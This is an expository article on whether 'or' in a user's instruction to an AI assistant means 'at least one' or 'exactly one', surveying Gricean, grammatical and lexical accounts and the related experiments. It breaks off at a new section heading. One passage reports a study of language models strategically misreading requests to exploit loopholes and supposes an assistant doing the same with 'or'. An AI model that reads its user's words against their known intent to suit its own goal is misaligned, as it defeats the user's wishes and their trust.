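# Inclusive and Exclusive "Or" in Instructions to AI Systems

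## Two readings of "or" in an instruction

"Send the report to Dana or Priya" is a disjunctive instruction, meaning an order or request that contains the word "or". Linguists call a sentence or phrase joined by "or", such as "Dana or Priya", a disjunction, and the parts on either side of the "or" the disjuncts. A user who gives an AI assistant this instruction may want at least one of the two people to have the report, or may want only one of them to have it.

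Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to Dana or Priya. On the inclusive reading, the user wants at least one of them to receive it, so sending it to both is fine. On the exclusive reading, the user wants exactly one of them to receive it, so sending it to both is a mistake, and perhaps one the assistant cannot undo. Sending it to only one of them satisfies both readings, and sending it to neither fails both. The assistant could also ask what the user meant, but then nobody has the report until the user replies.

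Logicians lay out the difference in a truth table, which gives the truth value of a compound sentence for every combination of values of its parts. Here is the table for "The assistant sent the report to Dana or Priya":

| It went to Dana | It went to Priya | Inclusive "or" | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
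| false | false | false | false |

The "or" of standard logic, written ∨, is the inclusive one. The two columns differ only in the top row, which has a practical consequence: an assistant that sends the report to exactly one person has satisfied both readings. (It may still have picked the wrong person, which is a separate problem.)

When there are more than two names, the exclusive column needs a rule that the assistant mails exactly one person, which is presumably what the user meant. A programmer might handle "Dana, Priya or Sam" by applying exclusive "or" twice, first to Priya and Sam and then to Dana and the result. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a chain is also true when all three parts are true, so the assistant could mail all three people and pass the check.

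The table also doesn't apply directly to instructions, because "Send the report to Dana or Priya" is neither true nor false. The logician Aloni's *Utility and implicatures of imperatives* instead uses compliance conditions, which state what has to be true for the hearer to have complied. A hearer complies with an order to do A or B by doing A or B, so the table carries over if "true" is replaced with "complied with". Much of the research on "or" concerns statements, and this step is needed to apply it to orders. However, the step guarantees only that the literal meanings match. What hearers infer beyond the literal meaning could still differ between statements and orders.

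### Entailment and implicature

Whether the ban on "both" is part of the meaning of "or" depends on which of two kinds of inference it is. An entailment of a sentence is something that must be true if the sentence is true, by its literal meaning alone. "Priya sent the report on Tuesday" entails "Priya sent the report" because no situation makes the first sentence true and the second false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) uses the same test for a valid argument. A speaker cannot take back an entailment without contradiction, as in "Priya sent the report on Tuesday, but she never sent it".

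A conversational implicature is weaker. A hearer infers it by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative, and the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) takes an example from a collection of recorded telephone calls: "Some places nail them for tax." A hearer will infer that not all places do, but the speaker could have added "in fact, they all do", and the first remark would still have been true.

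This example is a scalar implicature, which suggests that a stronger statement the speaker could have made does not hold. "All" is stronger than "some", and "and" is stronger than inclusive "or", so "or" may suggest "not and" just as "some" suggests "not all". But people draw these inferences much more readily for some pairs of words than for others, a pattern that *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls scalar diversity. A result about "some" is therefore only indirect evidence about "or".

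The logician Alfred Tarski held that everyday "or" has two senses, inclusive and exclusive. Later scholars, following the philosopher Paul Grice, hold that English "or" has only the inclusive sense and that listeners infer "not both" from how people converse.

The dispute affects how firmly the assistant should hold the exclusive reading. If "not both" is an implicature, the user's words never ruled out sending the report to both people. The assistant inferred the ban, and could have reason enough to drop it if, for example, Dana and Priya both sit on the committee that has to read the report. If "or" has an exclusive sense and the user meant it that way, the ban was part of the instruction.

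### Four questions about one "or"

The inclusive reading alone does not determine what the assistant should do, because "or" raises other questions that are easy to confuse with one another. The table lists each question with the inference that answers it and words a user could add to make the answer explicit.

| Question | Inference that answers it | Words that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is one recipient enough? | "At least one", an entailment | "One of them will do" |
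| Does the user forbid sending it to both? | "Not both", the exclusive inference | "But not both", or "or both" |
| May the assistant choose which? | Free choice | "It's up to you" |
| Does the user know which one they want? | Ignorance inference | "I can't remember which" |

The two readings share only the top line. In both columns of the truth table, the sentence is true when exactly one person has the report, so one recipient is enough, whereas "and" would have required two. "Enough" refers here only to the number of recipients, so it does not follow that either person will do.

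Free choice is the inference from "you may do A or B" to "you may do A, and you may do B". Orders with "or" can invite a similar inference. Kaufmann (2016), in *Free choice is a form of dependence*, argues that they don't always do so, contrary to what most writers on the subject have assumed. In one of her examples, someone who wants to get to the station is told: "Take the bus or the tram, I can't remember which." Only one option is right, and the traveller doesn't know which. A user who types "Send it to Dana or Priya, I forget who handles this" puts the assistant in the same position, and picking a name at random would be a poor way to comply.

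In another of Kaufmann's examples, someone asks what to do with a letter of congratulation on a friend's new relationship and is told, "Post it or burn it, depending on whether they are still together." The speaker does not know which action is right but knows what settles it. The equivalent for the assistant would be "Send it to Dana or Priya, depending on who is on duty." The assistant should check the rota, and has no reason to choose for itself or go back to the user.

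Permission to choose is also different from permission to do both. Kaufmann reports that most authors think "You may slip the letter into the letter-box or burn it" leaves open whether the hearer may do both. Her own view is that the sentence neither grants that option nor explicitly prohibits it. If "ought" replaces "may", nobody disputes that the hearer has to do one of the two, but the status of doing both is again unclear. (A letter is an awkward test case because burning it rules out posting it afterwards, whereas an assistant can copy a report as often as it likes.) If plain orders work the same way as these "may" and "ought" sentences, then "Send the report to Dana or Priya, it's up to you" lets the assistant choose the recipient but leaves unclear whether it may send the report to both.

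The ignorance inference, that the speaker does not know which disjunct is true, comes naturally with statements. Someone who says "The report is with Dana or Priya" probably does not know who has it. With an order, the natural assumption is that the user does not mind which option is chosen. But the same words can express either attitude, as an old example from the linguists Mats Rooth and Barbara Partee shows. "Mary is looking for a maid or a cook" can mean that either would satisfy her, or that she wants one in particular and the speaker does not know which. An assistant told "Dana needs the contract or the invoice" has to work out whether either document will do, or whether Dana wants a specific one and the user has forgotten which.

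### "Or" in the action and "or" in the description

In "Send the report to Dana or Priya", the "or" separates actions the assistant might take. In "Delete every file that is a draft or a duplicate", there is only one action, and the "or" helps describe which files to delete. A file that is both a draft and a duplicate fits that description on the inclusive reading but not on the exclusive one, so the assistant would delete it only on the inclusive reading. It is hard to imagine a user who wants to delete drafts and duplicates but keep the files that are both.

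Linguists call positions like this one, such as under "not" or inside "every file that is ...", downward-entailing, which means that replacing a phrase there with a narrower one preserves truth. If the assistant deleted every file that is a draft, then it deleted every file that is a draft from May. The position also reverses which reading of "or" is more demanding. The exclusive reading is more demanding when "or" joins two actions, because it forbids doing both, but inside "every file that is ..." the inclusive reading is, because it also covers the files that fit both descriptions.

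Tarski's two examples, quoted in *Notes to Disjunction* (Aloni 2024), happen to fall on opposite sides of this line. In his inclusive example, a bookstore notice offers a reduction to customers who are teachers or college students. The "or" is part of a description, and a teacher who is also a student would still get the reduction. In his exclusive example, the "or" is between two activities. A child has asked to go on a hike in the morning and to the theatre in the afternoon, and an adult replies, "No, we are going on a hike or we are going to the theatre". This example is weaker because, as the logic textbook published under the collective name Gamut objected, the "No" already implies that the child will not get both, so the "or" itself need not be exclusive.

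The reading of "or" also depends on the subject matter, not just on the word's position. UT Austin's *Ambiguity of some logical operators*, a teaching page on logic, includes a sentence saying that one of two horses or the other will win tomorrow's race. That "or" is exclusive because of how races work. The "or" in a sentence about buying a calculus textbook from the university shop or from Amazon is exclusive because students do not buy the same textbook twice. The page leaves "You can have cake or pie for dessert" open, since the diner may or may not have to choose. The Dana-or-Priya request is ambiguous in the same way, because an email can have two recipients and people often copy a second person in.

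Sometimes the wording of an instruction leaves the meaning of "or" unclear. "Archive the drafts or the duplicates" could mean that the assistant should archive one group and leave the other alone, or that it should archive anything that belongs to either. "Convert every file to PDF or Word" could mean that the assistant may choose a format for each file, or that it must choose one format for the whole folder. The same pattern occurs in statements, where "Every man sang or danced" can be true even if some men didn't sing and some didn't dance.

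### What depends on the reading

Anyone who builds a system that turns English into code or formal logic has to choose between the inclusive and exclusive readings of "or". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. It always uses the exclusive formula for "either ... or" and flags the sentence as ambiguous. For lists of categories, it uses the inclusive reading unless the text explicitly makes the options incompatible. These conventions keep a dataset consistent, and the flag lets other researchers choose differently, but applying the "either ... or" rule to users' instructions would sometimes misinterpret them. "Nobody ate either rice or beans" means that nobody ate rice and nobody ate beans, whereas the exclusive formula would allow for people who ate both.

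Standard logic is also an unreliable guide to the question of choice. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a comparison of language models on logical inferences, classifies free choice as formally invalid but intuitively acceptable. A developer who graded an assistant strictly by standard logic would mark it wrong for concluding from "You may send it to Dana or Priya" that it may send it to Dana.

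A different worry for users is that an assistant might understand what they meant but act on another reading that suits it better. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested this with the word "some". The experimenters told a model to comply with a user's request for some of a set of objects, gave it other instructions that conflicted with the request, and recorded how many objects it would hand over. In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, to distinguish a misunderstanding from a convenient misreading. Some models strategically misread the request in some scenarios but not others. The experiment did not cover "or", and scalar diversity is a reason not to assume that models would misread it at the same rates. But "or" could be exploited in the same way. An assistant with a standing goal of keeping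 the whole team informed could send the report to both Dana and Priya and justify this by citing the truth table for inclusive "or".

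## The conversational account of "not both"

On the conversational account, a hearer can work out "not both" from the user's choice of "or" over "and". An assistant that sends the report to both people has therefore misread the user, though it may be right that the literal meaning of "or" is inclusive. The account goes back to Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires (the maxim of Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false (Quality) and keep to what is relevant (Relation).

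Linguists developed the account for statements, so a statement is the place to start. Suppose a friend says, "Asher will order beer or wine." The hearer can reason as follows:

1. Literally, the sentence means that Asher will order at least one of the two drinks.
2. The friend could have said "Asher will order beer and wine". This is a stronger sentence, because it entails the one with "or" and the one with "or" does not entail it.
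3. If the friend believed the stronger sentence, and it was relevant, a cooperative speaker would have used it.
4. So the friend does not believe that Asher will order both.
5. The friend presumably has an opinion about whether Asher will order both.
6. So the friend believes that Asher will not order both.

The fifth line is easy to miss, but the sixth doesn't follow from the fourth without it. Let K stand for "the speaker is certain that", B for "Asher will order beer" and W for "Asher will order wine". The weak conclusion, ¬K(B ∧ W), is that the speaker is not certain that Asher will order both, which is also true of a speaker who has no idea. The strong conclusion, K¬(B ∧ W), is that the speaker is certain that Asher won't order both. To get from the weak conclusion to the strong one, the hearer has to assume that the speaker is certain one way or the other, or K(B ∧ W) ∨ K¬(B ∧ W). Linguists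 call this the assumption that the speaker is opinionated.

Early versions of the procedure left that assumption out. In 1972 the linguist Laurence Horn arranged words in scales of strength, such as ⟨or, and⟩ and ⟨some, all⟩. In 1979 Gerald Gazdar used these scales in a mechanism where the listener replaces a word with the next one up its scale and concludes that the speaker is certain the resulting sentence is false. Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, takes up an objection from Scott Soames and Horn that Grice's maxims support only the weak conclusion. Sauerland calls the weak conclusion a primary implicature and the strong one a secondary implicature.

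The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption problematic. The friend apparently said "or" because they didn't know which drink Asher would choose, so it is unclear why they would know whether he will choose both. One possible answer is that people often know this sort of thing from habit or custom. If Asher never has more than one drink with dinner, the friend can rule out both without being able to predict which he will choose. But then the hearer has to guess what the friend knows, and the guess will be better for some speakers and subjects than for others. Geurts, in *Implicature as a Discourse Phenomenon*, makes this guess explicit in a parallel case. When Jack says "Jill read some of Derrida's books", a hearer concludes that she hasn't read them all, partly because Jack is generally well-informed about her reading.

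The same reasoning also produces the ignorance inference. Sauerland proposes that the hearer compares the "or" sentence with each disjunct on its own as well as with the "and" sentence. The friend could have said "Asher will order beer" and didn't, so the friend is not certain that Asher will order beer, and by the same argument is not certain about wine. The hearer can't go further and conclude that the friend is certain Asher won't order beer. The friend has said that Asher will order at least one of the drinks, so being certain there will be no beer would make the friend certain of wine, which the hearer has already ruled out. The only consistent result is that the friend considers each drink possible and does not know which it will be. The "not both" inference creates no such contradiction, so the hearer can still draw it.

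Sauerland's procedure also gives the right result for three disjuncts, where applying exclusive "or" twice does not. From "The report went to Dana, Priya or Sam", the hearer can infer that no two of them received it. Together with the literal meaning, this leaves exactly one recipient.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

Each assumption in the derivation can be false, and the reasoning then stops at a different point.

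If the friend has never met Asher and knows only that he wants alcohol and that the restaurant serves nothing but beer and wine, the hearer draws only the weak conclusion that the friend doesn't believe Asher will order both. The friend has no view on whether he might.

The reasoning stops earlier if "both" is irrelevant to the purpose of the conversation. Suppose the question was whether Asher will need a lift home, and he will need one if he drinks any alcohol. "He'll order beer or wine" answers it. Saying "and" would add information about the drinks but not about the lift, so a friend who expected Asher to order both would have no particular reason to mention it. Sauerland describes the "not both" inference from "or" as independent of context, but one of his examples makes that doubtful. A boy called Kai gets a small reward for washing his hair, a medium one for eating broccoli or peas,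 and a big one for cleaning his room. If a parent says at bedtime that Kai had broccoli or peas, Sauerland notes, the hearer infers that he didn't clean his room. Whether he ate both vegetables makes no difference to the reward, so the hearer has little reason to conclude anything about that.

A speaker may also be withholding information. In one of Grice's examples, a parent who has hidden a prize for a treasure hunt tells the children that it is in the garden or in the attic. The parent knows where it is, but the children can't assume that the parent would have said something more specific if the parent believed it, because the game forbids the parent to be specific.

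These examples are all statements. With an instruction, the opinion that matters is about what the speaker wants. A user who writes "Send the report to Dana or Priya" may know every relevant fact about Dana and Priya and still never have considered whether sending it to both would be acceptable. A user with no opinion on that has not ruled out both, which bears on whether an assistant should ask.

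### Cancelling, reinforcing and embedding

The best-known test for telling an implicature from an entailment is cancelling. "Asher will order beer or wine, or both" is acceptable, whereas "Asher will order beer or wine, or neither" withdraws the claim that he will order at least one. Horn's version of the test adds a continuation with "and possibly even", as in "Kai had peas or broccoli, and possibly he even had both". Horn held that such a continuation is acceptable only if the speaker would otherwise have implied its negation. Sauerland applies the test to a single disjunct and finds that "It's raining or John sneezed, and possibly it's even raining" is odd. That fits the derivation, in which the hearer never concludes that it isn't raining.

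If a speaker can cancel "not both", a hearer should treat it as a default that holds until there is evidence against it. Verhoeven and Horsten (2005), in *On the Exclusivity Implicature of 'Or'*, tried to write this default into a formal logic and met a problem that a programmer doing the same would also face. Standard logic permits the step from any sentence A to "A or B". A program that has stored the fact that Dana has the report could therefore derive that Dana or Priya has it, apply the default to get "not both", and conclude that Priya does not have it. The same steps would rule out everyone else. Verhoeven and Horsten's remedy is a logic in which "A or B" no longer follows once A is known, since a speaker who knew A would normally have said A. The default then applies only to disjunctions that a cooperative speaker could have asserted, and the system withdraws it when new information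 conflicts with it.

A speaker can also reinforce an implicature by stating it outright, without sounding redundant. In "Asher will order beer or wine, but not both", the second half rules out a possibility that the first half left open. Reinforcing an entailment is pointless by comparison, as in "Asher will order beer or wine, and he will order at least one of them".

Neither test rules out that "or" has two senses, because "or both" and "but not both" could simply indicate which sense the speaker meant, much as "the one by the river" indicates which kind of bank. (The linguist James Hurford even used "or both" as an argument for an exclusive sense.) Grice answered the two-senses view by putting "or" under a negation. If "or" had an exclusive sense, a speaker should be able to deny that Mary invited John or Bill on the grounds that she invited both, but such a denial sounds odd. Similarly,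 "Asher won't order beer or wine" means that he will order neither, whereas an exclusive "or" would allow him to order both.

The conversational account explains why the inference disappears under negation. "Not" is a downward-entailing context, so it reverses which sentence is stronger. "Asher won't order beer or wine" rules out more than "Asher won't order beer and wine", so a speaker who says "or" has already used the stronger sentence, and the hearer has no reason to wonder why the speaker didn't say "and". The implicature now comes from "and". Someone who says that Asher won't order beer and wine suggests that he will order one of them. Sauerland gives a similar example inside a description. "Every boy who eats peas and broccoli will stay healthy" suggests that eating only one of them is not enough for every boy.

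If the same reasoning applies to instructions, it explains why "Delete every file that is a draft or a duplicate" covers the files that are both. The user chose "or", which covers more files than "and". Gazdar's mechanism cannot produce the reversal, because he switched it off whenever a word such as "or" stood under negation or another logical operator. In Sauerland's account, the hearer tries swaps in both directions along the scale and keeps only those that produce a stronger sentence.

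### A silent "only"

The linguists Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector put the inference in the grammar instead. In their theory, a sentence can contain a silent operator, similar to "only", that linguists call the exhaustification operator and write as Exh. The word "or" keeps its inclusive meaning, and the operator adds "not both". Nicolae and Sauerland, in *A contest of strength*, define it like this, where Alt(p) is the set of alternatives to a sentence p:

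Exh(p) = p ∧ ∀q ∈ Alt(p) [p does not entail q → ¬q]

In words, p is true, and every alternative that p does not entail is false. For "Asher will order beer or wine", p is B ∨ W, and the alternatives are p itself and B ∧ W. Since p entails itself, the operator leaves it alone. It does not entail B ∧ W, so the operator negates that, and the result is (B ∨ W) ∧ ¬(B ∧ W), which is "beer or wine but not both". (Adding "beer" and "wine" as separate alternatives would require a more careful definition, because negating both of them would contradict p.)

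This calculation doesn't use any information about what the speaker knows. The sentence entails "not both" only when it contains the operator. Adding "or both" shows that the operator was absent or, in another version of the theory, that it was present but had no alternatives to negate. Spector proposes that the operator is always present with "either ... or" but optional with plain "or". This would explain why Nicolae and Sauerland find "Mary will visit John or Bill, and possibly both" fine, but not the same sentence with "either".

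For a simple sentence like the one about Asher, the two accounts usually arrive at the same place by different routes. They come apart when "or" sits inside a larger sentence. In the conversational account, the hearer reasons about the whole statement, because that is what the speaker chose to make. In the grammatical account, the operator can attach to part of a sentence. Chierchia's example is "Every student wrote a paper or made a classroom presentation". Suppose that there are ten students and that each did at least one of the two:

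| Where the operator is | Resulting meaning | If three students did both | If all ten did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Every student did at least one | true | true |
| Around the whole sentence | Every student did at least one, and not every student did both | true | false |
| Around "wrote a paper or made a classroom presentation" | Every student did exactly one | false | false |

The conversational account can derive the middle row as an implicature. It can't derive the bottom row by itself, because the stronger sentence the speaker avoided was "Every student wrote a paper and made a classroom presentation", and the denial of that sentence can be true even if three students did both. Chierchia held that hearers do understand the sentence as in the bottom row.

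Sauerland replies that they may get there with the help of background knowledge. Students seldom do more coursework than they have to, so if one assignment was enough, presumably nobody did two. He tests this with a sentence for which background knowledge supports the opposite conclusion: "Every student at MIT has read *LGB* or *Syntactic Structures*". Both books are by the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose work MIT students might well read thoroughly, so the conclusion that no student has read both seems much less plausible. A defender of the silent operator can say that it attaches to the whole sentence here. Plausibility then decides between the readings in either account, so the example doesn't refute either of them. A clear bottom-row reading that background knowledge cannot explain would help the grammatical side. Sauerland declined to say which prediction was right.

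French provides some support for the idea of a compulsory operator. According to work by Spector described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "soit ... soit" (roughly "either ... or") forces an exclusive inference in a simple sentence, and a speaker can't agree with the sentence and add that both are true. But after "Every student of mine studies *soit* German *soit* English", a speaker can reply "Absolutely! And some even study both", though not "Absolutely! And they even study both". The compulsory inference is therefore the one in the middle row of the table. An "or" that meant "exactly one" would have given the bottom row.

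### Objections from embedded "or"

Chierchia broke with Grice because of a more awkward kind of sentence, which Bernhard Schwarz discovered independently: "Kai had the broccoli or some of the peas last night." A hearer who knew that Kai had eaten all the peas would reply "No, he had all of the peas", so the sentence evidently suggests that he didn't. The obvious way to derive this, replacing "some" with "all" and denying the result, rules out too much. Denying "Kai had the broccoli or all of the peas" means denying both halves, so the hearer would have to conclude that Kai had no broccoli, which the speaker has left open.

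Sauerland answers with the proposal that also produced the ignorance inference, namely that each disjunct counts as an alternative on its own. "Kai had all of the peas" is then among the sentences the speaker could have used. The hearer can deny it without saying anything about the broccoli, which is the right result within Grice's framework. But if "A", "B" and "A and B" are alternatives to one another for any two sentences, then "It's raining" should suggest that John didn't sneeze. Sauerland blocks this with two connectives that aren't pronounced in any language, and admits that they are "more of a technical trick, than a real solution".

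Geurts offers another defense of the conversational account. If Jack begins a story with "A cousin of mine read some of Derrida's books", the standard procedure leads to the absurd conclusion that none of Jack's cousins has read them all. Geurts argues that the hearer instead asks why Jack said that this cousin read some of the books when he could have said all. Once the hearer has a particular cousin in mind, the inference is about that cousin, and no silent operator is needed. The same explanation would work for "A colleague of mine will order beer or wine". Geurts does not think it works for every inference that seems to arise inside a sentence, so it reduces the number of cases that need an operator but does not eliminate them.

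The grammatical account relies on a silent operator that may be present or absent in several positions, so it could fit almost any observation after the fact. Its defenders therefore need a rule for when hearers assume the operator is there. Nicolae and Sauerland use the Strongest Meaning Hypothesis, which says that hearers prefer the strongest available reading as long as it does not conflict with the context. In "Asher will order beer or wine", the operator makes the sentence stronger, so hearers assume it. Under "not", it would make the sentence weaker, because "It is not the case that Asher will order exactly one" is true if he orders neither and also if he orders both. Hearers therefore leave it out, and "Asher won't order beer or wine" means "neither", just as in the conversational account.

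The rule predicts that plain "or" should be as exclusive as "either ... or" whenever nothing in the context interferes, but many people feel a difference. Nicolae and Sauerland found this difference in English ratings only when the same participants saw both forms. They suggest that seeing both makes "either ... or" an alternative to plain "or", so that choosing the plain form implies something about the speaker's certainty.

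### Speakers who withhold information

In the conversational account, hearers infer ignorance and exclusivity by the same reasoning, which assumes that a speaker who believed a more informative sentence would have used it. If the hearer has reason to reject this assumption, both inferences should disappear. In the treasure hunt, the children do stop inferring that the parent doesn't know where the prize is. But this example can't show whether "not both" also disappears, because a single prize can't be in two places.

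Fox (2014), in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, proposed a better case. On a game show, five of 100 boxes contain a million dollars each. The host knows which five but may only give hints, and says, "There is money in box 20 or 25." Nobody concludes that the host is unsure. Yet in Fox's judgement, contestants still conclude that only one of the two boxes has money in it, and could fairly complain that the host had misled them if both did. A silent operator would explain this easily, because it adds "not both" however much the host is willing to reveal, and only the ignorance inference depends on Quantity.

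Cathy Agyemang tested Fox's judgement in 2020 and found support for it. But her participants might have reasoned that game show producers don't like to give money away, so perhaps only one of the boxes in a hint would pay out. Marty, Romoli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 202 participants in *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts* and added a game in which the boxes carry slime. The host of that game wants to slime as many celebrities as possible, so the producers' supposed stinginess can't explain a "not both" reading there.

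Each participant saw one kind of game and one wording of the hint, "box 20 or box 25" or the same with "or both" added. In the money game, an earlier contestant picked box 20 and won. The participant then chose between box 25 and any other box. Someone who had understood "not both" should avoid box 25, and 74% of choices went that way after the plain "or" hint, against 36% after "or both". In the slime game, the earlier contestant picked box 20 and got slimed, which makes box 25 the safe choice for anyone who had understood "not both". The figures were 74% and 24%. (Marty and colleagues dropped a version of both games that used dice, because of a mistake in the materials, so the results rest on the boxes alone.)

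In the "or both" groups, about a quarter of choices in the slime game and more than a third in the money game matched the exclusive reading, even though the hint had explicitly allowed for both boxes. The 74% figure therefore probably overstates how many people inferred "not both" from plain "or". The gap between the groups, 38 percentage points for money and 50 for slime, is a better guide. A further experiment with 203 new participants embedded the hint in a longer sentence; the host said that previous contestants "were unaware that" there was money in box 20 or 25. The gap remained, at 73% against 30% for money and 61% against 20% for slime.

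Marty and colleagues accept that this refutes the standard conversational account, but they think a modified version survives. In their version, the hearer asks whether the speaker is in a position to communicate a sentence, which requires believing it and being willing to share it. The contestant can conclude from the host's silence about box 20 only that the host either doesn't believe there is money in it or isn't willing to say so. The rules already guarantee that the host isn't willing, so the contestant learns nothing about what the host knows and doesn't infer that the host is ignorant.

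To get "not both", the modified account replaces the assumption that the speaker has an opinion with a broader one, called having an informative attitude: the speaker is in a position to communicate either a given sentence or its negation. The host can't be willing to announce that both boxes contain money, because this would reveal where the money is. The remaining possibility is that the host believes that they don't both contain money and is willing to tell the contestants, which the rules permit because it doesn't reveal which box to pick. The contestant can't make the same assumption about box 20 alone, because the host would then have to be willing to reveal that box 20 is empty, which combined with the hint would give away box 25. In ordinary conversation, speakers are normally willing to share what they know, so the modified account gives the same results as the old one.

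In *Ignorance and Grammar*, Meyer argues that neither side of this dispute can explain sentences such as "Al drank some or all of the beers". Meyer derives the ignorance inference in the grammar as well.

The weak point of the repair is the informative attitude. A host who knew that both boxes contained money and kept quiet about it would have given the same hint, so a contestant has no obvious reason to rule this out. Marty and colleagues answer that uncertain hearers tend to strengthen what they hear as far as the context allows. They add that the grammatical account needs a similar principle to explain why an uncertain hearer would assume the silent operator is there. With the repair, both accounts predict what the contestants did, so the game-show results no longer favour the silent operator over Grice.

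## The case for "not both" as literal meaning

On both Grice's account and the silent operator account, "or" is inclusive and "not both" comes from something other than its meaning. A simpler idea is that "or" itself can mean "one and not both".

### Two senses of one word

Many textbooks shared Tarski's view that "or" has two senses, and some dictionaries went further. According to Pelletier's *Or*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* recognised only the exclusive sense, explaining that "either may be agreed to, but not both".

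The main argument for this view is that it matches people's intuitions. If a menu says that coffee or tea comes with the meal, a diner who demands both seems to have misread it. Pelletier answers that people expect many things from an utterance that aren't part of its meaning. Since the two senses differ only when both disjuncts are true, the only decisive evidence would be an "or" sentence that is false because both are true. Robert Barrett and Alfred Stenner made the same point in 1971, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disjunction says that no author had yet produced such a sentence.

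The usual examples don't show that "or" literally means "not both". "Today is either Monday or Tuesday" can't show this, because no day is both. Other sentences remain true when both disjuncts are true. Pelletier once said that he would be with either Arlene or Suzi that night, then went to a bar with Arlene and met Suzi there. The three of them spent the rest of the night together, and nobody would say that he had lied.

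Pelletier finds permissions harder to explain. A child asks for cake and cookies, and the mother replies, "You may have cake or cookies, make a choice." One of his answers is that she could still let the child have a cookie too, as a later reward for quick homework, and that this would contradict her earlier statement if its "or" were exclusive. This isn't very convincing, because the reward is a new permission, which she can give even if she had originally ruled out having both.

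Pelletier also gives a version of Grice's argument from negation. The negation of "Arlene wants a margarita or a grasshopper" (a grasshopper is a cocktail) seems to be "Arlene wants neither a margarita nor a grasshopper". If "or" were exclusive, the negation would be "Arlene wants a margarita if and only if she wants a grasshopper".

Someone who believes "or" has two senses could reply that "neither ... nor" negates only the inclusive one. English should then have an ordinary way to negate the exclusive sense, but one is hard to find. *FOLIO* (2022), a dataset of English reasoning problems with logical translations, reports that such sentences are cumbersome to write. It spells out the two cases in which exclusive "or" is false, as in "Each morning, John either works out and stretches, or he does neither".

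"Not both" could also be part of the literal meaning even if "or" has only one sense. Pelletier considers whether some sentences are shortened forms of "A or B but not both", with "but not both" deleted. An assistant would then have to follow words that the user left out. Pelletier thinks English has little need for a rule allowing this deletion, because so few of the supposed exclusive examples turn out to be exclusive when examined.

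### The argument from "or both"

Hurford (1974) observed that "John is an American or a Californian" sounds odd. Being a Californian entails being an American, and Hurford concluded that a disjunction is unacceptable when one disjunct entails the other. "John or Mary, or both, came to the party" sounds fine, but it would break this rule if the first "or" were inclusive, because "both came" would entail "John or Mary came". If the first "or" is exclusive, "both came" contradicts "John or Mary came", so neither disjunct entails the other. Hurford inferred that English has an exclusive "or" as well as an inclusive one.

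Gazdar replied that Hurford's reasoning applies to more than "or". "John ate some of the cookies or he ate all of them" is also acceptable, although eating all of them entails eating some. By Hurford's reasoning, "some" would need a second sense, "some but not all", and so would other words that form scales. Gazdar proposed instead that any such sentence is acceptable if the weaker disjunct could carry an implicature that rules out the stronger one.

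Pelletier's example "You may have salami, or else pastrami or even both" adds to the problems for Hurford. The sentence is a little clumsy but makes sense. "Both" is paired with "pastrami" alone and entails it, so making either "or" exclusive doesn't remove the entailment. Pelletier concluded that Hurford's principle is not a rule of grammar, and that people just tend to avoid redundancy.

Chierchia, Fox and Spector kept the principle and used their silent "only" to explain the exceptions. This "only" can attach to the first disjunct, turning "some" into "only some" and "John or Mary" into "John or Mary but not both". It can also turn "pastrami" into "only pastrami", which explains Pelletier's example. Singh (2008), in *On the Interpretation of Disjunction*, explains why they preferred this to Gazdar's account. If someone says that Peter solved the first two problems or solved all of them,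 hearers understand "only the first two, or all". Gazdar's mechanism can't produce an implicature inside a disjunct, so it predicts that the sentence means no more than "Peter solved the first two".

Singh found that the order of the disjuncts matters. "John ate all of the cookies or he ate some of them" sounds odd, even though a silent "only" before "some" should make it acceptable. The sentence sounds fine when "only" is spoken. Singh argues that hearers compare each new disjunct with what came before it too early for the silent "only" to help.

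Singh also argues that Hurford's principle is too weak. Neither disjunct of "John was born in Russia or in Asia" entails the other, but the sentence is odd because Russia lies partly in Asia. Singh therefore requires the disjuncts to be incompatible. "Or" can still be inclusive under this requirement. In "John is tall or fat", a silent "only" on the first disjunct gives "only tall, or fat". This makes the disjuncts incompatible, but the sentence is still true if John is both, because the second disjunct covers that case.

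Linguists still disagree about why Hurford's odd sentences are odd. *Varieties of Hurford disjunctions* (Marty and Romoli, 2022) tries three new variants and finds problems for the major explanations. Hurford's argument therefore rests on a disputed principle. Even if the principle is right, "some or all" suggests that the exclusive reading comes from something more general than the word "or".

### Three names

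Longer lists are also a problem for an exclusive "or", because applying it twice to three names lets the assistant email all three people. The table works this out for "Email Ana, Ben or Cy", translated as (A xor B) xor C, where "xor" is the exclusive "or" of the truth table:

| Who got the email | A xor B | (A xor B) xor C | Exactly one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | false | false | no |
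| Ana | true | true | yes |
| Cy | false | true | yes |
| Ana and Ben | false | false | no |
| Ana and Cy | true | false | no |
| All three | false | true | no |

In the last row, A xor B is false and C is true, so the whole formula is true. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach seems to have been the first to point this out, in 1947. In general, a chain of xors is true when an odd number of its parts are true, so with five names the assistant could email one, three or five people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no natural language has a word that works like this.

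This rules out xor as the meaning of "or", but not every exclusive meaning. One repair is to apply "or" to the whole list at once and define the result as true when exactly one item is true. With two names, this gives the same answers as xor. It also fits English grammar, where "or" can join any number of items, whereas xor joins two at a time. But this definition has to be stipulated. Inclusive "or" needs no such rule, because it means "at least one" however the names are grouped. The other common repair is Sauerland's conversational one, which keeps "or" inclusive.

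### Words that seem to mean "exactly one"

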